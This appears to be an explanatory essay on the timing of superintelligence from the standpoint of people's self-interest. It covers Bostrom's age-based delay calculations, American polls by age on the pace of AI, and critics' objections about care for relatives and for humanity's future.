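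In the simulation, the writer had a 10% chance of dying before AGI, a 35% chance of dying because of it, a 43% chance of living to see a cure for ageing and a 12% chance of surviving AGI but dying without a cure. Most of the 10% must come from scenarios in which AGI arrives decades after 2034, because an American of 30 has about a 0.13% chance of dying within the year, and 11 years at that rate would add up to only about 1.4%.

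The writer concluded that safety work and healthy living were much better choices than accelerating AI, probably even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. Acceleration reduces the chance of dying before AGI but increases the chance of dying because of it, and this writer's chance of dying because of AGI was already more than three times their chance of dying before it.

The post also estimates that living healthily and avoiding danger might raise a person's chance of surviving until AGI by about one percentage point, while one person's safety work might lower the chance of catastrophe by a few millionths. For a selfish person, then, looking after their health matters thousands of times more than anything they could do about AI, although safety work also protects everybody else.

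The argument against acceleration is weaker under the post's alternative assumptions, which its writer considers more conventional. These put the median date for AGI at 2056 and have the risk of catastrophe fall from 15% in 2023 to 1% in 2060, a relative decline of about 7% a year. On the example schedule, a person who was 22 in 2023 would do best with a launch in about 2047, so a selfish 22-year-old who expected AGI in 2056 would have had some reason to want it nine years sooner.

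Several prominent forecasts are now much earlier. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei expected AI as capable as all humans within two years, and Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless governments intervene. These forecasters expect rapid progress, so their views are not directly comparable with the 2023 Metaculus median. If they are right, far fewer people will die while waiting. On the example schedule, an 80-year-old has an 80% chance of living four more years, to 2030, but only a 58% chance of living eight more, to 2034.

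If superintelligence arrives earlier, there is less time for safety research, which strengthens the case for a pause for most people. Suppose superintelligence is due in 2030 and research removes 10% of the risk a year. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, only people over about 77 should want it sooner than 2030. If the risk today is 20%, the dividing age is about 64.

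## What people of different ages say they want

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, most people in every age group want caution on AI, and in several polls the oldest want it most. If people judged AI only by their own chances of living to benefit from it, young adults would instead be the keenest to slow it down, and the old and the sick would be the least keen.

### Polls on the speed of AI

The best match with the prediction is a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% thought the speed was "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of people aged 60 and over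 answered "too fast".

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported a similar pattern in December 2025. Eight in ten of the 1,001 registered voters surveyed preferred careful AI development over rapid development that would keep the US ahead of countries like China. Voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to want the slower pace.

Other polls on speed found either no age gap or the opposite one. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found that between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Older people were the most likely to think so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults interviewed in September, concludes that Americans want to slow AI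 but not stop it, and that their views "don't closely follow age".

The age gap is often widest on questions about safety or regulation, where it mostly runs against the prediction. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a Harris poll that asked whether businesses should get AI right even if that slows progress. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June poll in which an advocacy group asked 1,007 likely voters whether the government should review advanced models before release, or avoid new review requirements and help companies develop AI quickly. Fox News asked voters whether regulating AI was urgent, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether there was too little regulation.

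| Poll | Cautious answer | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Pointer | AI is developing too fast | 70% (under 30) | 60% (60 and over) |
| Harris, in The Daily Beast | Get AI right, even if slower | 74% (Gen Z) | 91% (Boomers) |
| AIPI | Focus on safety review | 55% (18–34) | 78% (65 and over) |
| Fox News | Regulating AI is urgent | 69% (under 30) | 84% (65 and over) |
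| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Too little regulation | 74% (18–29) | 70% (65 and over) |

The four-point gap in the Annenberg poll could easily be chance, because each of those age groups had fewer than 300 people. The 23-point gap in the AIPI poll is much too large to be chance, even with groups of that size. But someone who wants safety reviews doesn't necessarily want superintelligence later, since they could support a review that took two weeks.

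A polling firm working for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025 directly whether they supported a pause. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe. It doesn't give that figure by age, but it does give ages for the 64% who thought superhuman AI should never be built, or only once people had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Of that group, 45% were 55 or older. People of that age are roughly 38% of US adults, so about three quarters of them must have held this view, compared with 57% of younger adults.

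In two of these polls, the middle age groups were the most open to rapid AI development. Only 63% of Millennials in the Harris poll preferred slower AI, and adults aged 30 to 49 were the least likely in the Annenberg poll to want more regulation. One possible reason is that people's answers depend more on how useful they find AI today than on how many years they have left. In Pew's data, people in their thirties and forties were the most likely to expect AI to be good for them personally, and 43% of workers in that age group used chatbots at work, compared with 18% of workers aged 65 and over.

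None of these polls breaks down answers by health, so they don't show whether seriously ill people want AI sooner. They also cover only the United States. Opinion could be quite different in poorer countries, where people of a given age have less time left to live.

### Why answers may not follow self-interest

A 75-year-old's view that AI is moving too fast can be consistent with their self-interest. If the catastrophe risk is 50% and safety progress is 10% a year, even an 80-year-old does best with a three-year delay. But self-interest doesn't explain why old people would want more caution than the young.

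Different beliefs about the risk probably can't explain the difference between age groups on their own. On the example schedule, an 80-year-old who put the risk at 80% would want to wait six years, while a 30-year-old who put it at 5% would want to wait more than 13. But if the 30-year-old also discounted the future at 3% and expected quality of life to double after launch, they would want to launch immediately.

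Old people are also less sure how AI will affect them personally. In the February survey by Pew Research Center, 29% of people aged 65 and over said they didn't know, compared with 12% of those under 30. Only 23% of the older group used chatbots, compared with 66% of the younger group. Old people may be cautious because AI is unfamiliar, but these figures don't show that.

The Bryson Gillette survey makes that less convincing. It tested people's knowledge of what current AI systems can do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI banned or held back until it was safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or older. Daily AI users were more open than average to unrestricted development, so using AI and understanding it seem to affect opinion in different directions.

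Worry about jobs could make young people want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to their lifespan. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to take away jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, compared with 63% of people 65 and over, most of whom no longer work. YouGov also found young adults more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. So a poll that shows young people wanting more caution, as the AP-NORC poll does, may match the prediction by coincidence.

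The evidence on jobs is mixed, though. A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect fewer jobs. Worry about work can also be strong at any working age. A 58-year-old truck driver told the Los Angeles Times that his main concern was that self-driving trucks would eliminate jobs, including his own.

Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. People who expect companies to misuse AI may doubt that they would ever benefit from it, and under the timing model that doubt is a good reason to wait.

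### Whether people want much longer lives

The predicted conflict between ages depends heavily on people wanting the extra centuries of life. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to build AI as capable as human experts. Only 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22% thought it was a bad one. The gap may partly reflect how people feel about the two kinds of AI, but it suggests that many people who would welcome cures for diseases are less enthusiastic about ending death.

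The survey doesn't give these answers by age, and the polls on AI that do report age don't include a question about wanting to live for centuries. The closest evidence comes from the hospital patients over 80 who refused to trade away even a month or two of life, but they were protecting the time they already had, and someone can want every remaining month of an ordinary life without wanting to live to 1,000.

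Several LessWrong readers thought most people do not want extreme longevity. One pointed out that societies give it almost no priority and tend to view it negatively. Another thought that many people, not only religious ones, might find a world of superintelligence and biological immortality nearly as unwelcome as the end of humanity. These are only impressions, but if they are right, old and young people have much less to disagree about.

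Doubt about the medicine also makes old people more patient. Suppose an 80-year-old thinks there is only a 1% chance that a successful launch would bring 1,400 years of life, and otherwise expects to live an ordinary lifespan. Their tolerable risk today falls from 31% to about 16%. At a starting risk of 50%, their best delay rises from three years to about six. At 20%, they should wait a little over a year, whereas they should want to launch at once if they were certain of the medicine. An old person who has heard promises of miracle cures all their life could reasonably be that sceptical.

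### Care for grandchildren and care for parents

One LessWrong reader described Bostrom's outlook as that of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". The remark about age is fair, since Americans don't reach the death rate Bostrom uses for an average person until they are 74. The remark about family is less fair, because he does consider relatives.

He guesses that old people's care for their grandchildren and young people's care for their elders roughly cancel out. He adds that friendship doesn't clearly favour either side, because very old people have outlived many of their friends and very young people have not yet met many of theirs.

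The cancellation is exact if people care about each other equally. For the 70-year-old and her 30-year-old grandchild in the earlier example, equal concern doubles the weight of each person's interests, so the best joint delay stays at 10.5 years.

Giving within families is less even. Parents support their children for many years, grandparents help look after grandchildren, and inheritances mostly pass down. In rich countries, taxes fund much of the support for old people through pensions and health care, so this support is weaker evidence of how much individuals care for their own relatives. If the grandmother cares about her grandchild as much as about herself, but the grandchild gives her interests only a quarter of the weight of their own, the best joint delay rises to about 12 years. Bostrom's guess is therefore off by a year or two in this case, which is small compared with the other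 uncertainties.

However, the money people give their relatives is a poor measure of how much they love them. A son might give his mother nothing because she has a good pension, yet still be desperate for a treatment that would save her.

Caring about relatives changes the delay people would tell a pollster they want much more than it changes the joint date. A 70-year-old who cared about three 30-year-old grandchildren as much as about herself would choose a delay of about 15 years, more than twice as long as she would for her own sake. A 30-year-old who cared about two 70-year-old grandparents as much as about himself would choose about nine years instead of 24, so the older person would want the later launch. Care for relatives could therefore produce the pattern in several of the polls even if people of different ages believed the same things about AI, although no pollster seems to have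 asked whose interests people had in mind.

### Whether people also care about humanity's future

Some of Bostrom's critics object that he leaves out existing people's concern for whether humanity continues after them. One LessWrong reader argued that most people have a strong if muddled concern for humanity's future, and that ignoring it misrepresents even what living people want. The reader compared the person-affecting analysis to advice for a sociopath who would kill anyone to reach a goal, and said it "obviously shouldn't be the basis of societal decision-making".

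The reader supported this with a thought experiment in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. The reader predicted that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, yet it would not count as a loss in a calculation that includes only the length and quality of existing lives.

In Bostrom's launch-now-or-never model, an average person should refuse any launch with less than about a 3% chance of success. Hardly any historical scheme for eternal life came close to that, so the critic overstated the case by also claiming that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything on extremely slim chances of immortality.

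Bostrom replied that working out what follows from a single moral view is normal philosophical practice. He also denied that the person-affecting view is unusually narrow, arguing that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now and relatively little to foreigners alive today. He said that "benefit currently existing citizens" describes politics better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live, and that governments may even harm future generations on balance by borrowing to pay for present consumption.

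The critic answered that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste centuries ahead, and that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. That seems right. Bostrom's comparison shows that politics is far from impartial between generations, but the critic's argument does not depend on impartiality.

Another reader, who favours faster AI, questioned whether the concern is strong, citing how people save and spend, falling birth rates, and greenhouse gas emissions that keep rising despite decades of debate. The reader also quoted a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad".

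This evidence counts against the idea that people care strongly about the distant future, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to it. Couples have fewer children for many reasons, including money and work, and people without children can still want humanity to survive. Emissions are hard to cut partly because each country pays for its own cuts while others share the benefit. A person can also think extinction is terrible without thinking it is uniquely terrible.

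Even a weak concern for future generations could change the preferred launch date, because waiting slightly past the best delay reduces a person's life expectancy very little. One LessWrong reader tested this by rerunning Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. The table applies the same method at different ages, for sacrifices of 10% and 1%. It uses the example schedule, a 50% starting risk and 10% yearly progress.

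| Age now | Best delay for oneself | Giving up 1% | Giving up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 years | 29 years | 39 years |
| 50 | 15 years | 18 years | 24 years |
| 70 | 6.7 years | 8.3 years | 12 years |
| 80 | 3 years | 4.2 years | 7 years |
| 90 | None | 7 months | 2.5 years |

For a 50-year-old, the 10% sacrifice would lower the catastrophe risk at launch from about 10% to 4%. An 80-year-old making the same sacrifice would still launch at a risk of 24%, which anyone who cared greatly about future generations would find intolerable. A modest concern for humanity therefore lengthens the delay at every age, but people of different ages would still disagree about when to launch, and the question of how much risk future generations should bear would remain open.

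The claim that self-interest shouldn't decide the matter doesn't depend on these surveys. Even if most people were indifferent to humanity's future, a critic could say they were wrong to be. On the other side, a defender of the person-affecting view noted on LessWrong that some people who devote their lives to helping others hold it sincerely, because they see no kindness in creating new happy people while existing ones suffer.

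Other critics wanted the analysis to include preferences unrelated to posterity, such as wanting to live in a world one understands. Bostrom suggested that AI might help with that by explaining things better, and noted that most people already don't understand how most technology works. His reply answers the worry about understanding, but not the more general complaint that a person may want things from the future that a count of healthy years can't capture.

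### One 58-year-old's reasons

Häggström, who gives his age as 58, finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent". He rejects Bostrom's calculation but accepts much of what goes into it. He agrees that an aligned superintelligence would have excellent prospects of radically extending life. He also thinks that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. These are one person's views and can't represent those of his age group.

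His main complaint is that the model counts people's wellbeing and not what they want. He cares about future generations, but Bostrom's discussion of concern for others covers only people alive today. He considers the reply that people are confused and would want an early launch if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject every kind of paternalism, but he rejects one that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone.

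Häggström doesn't argue from his own life expectancy, though he could. With 10% yearly progress on the example schedule, a purely selfish person his age, 58, should want to wait about 11 and a half years if the starting risk is 50%, six to seven years if it is 20%, and about three years if it is 10%.
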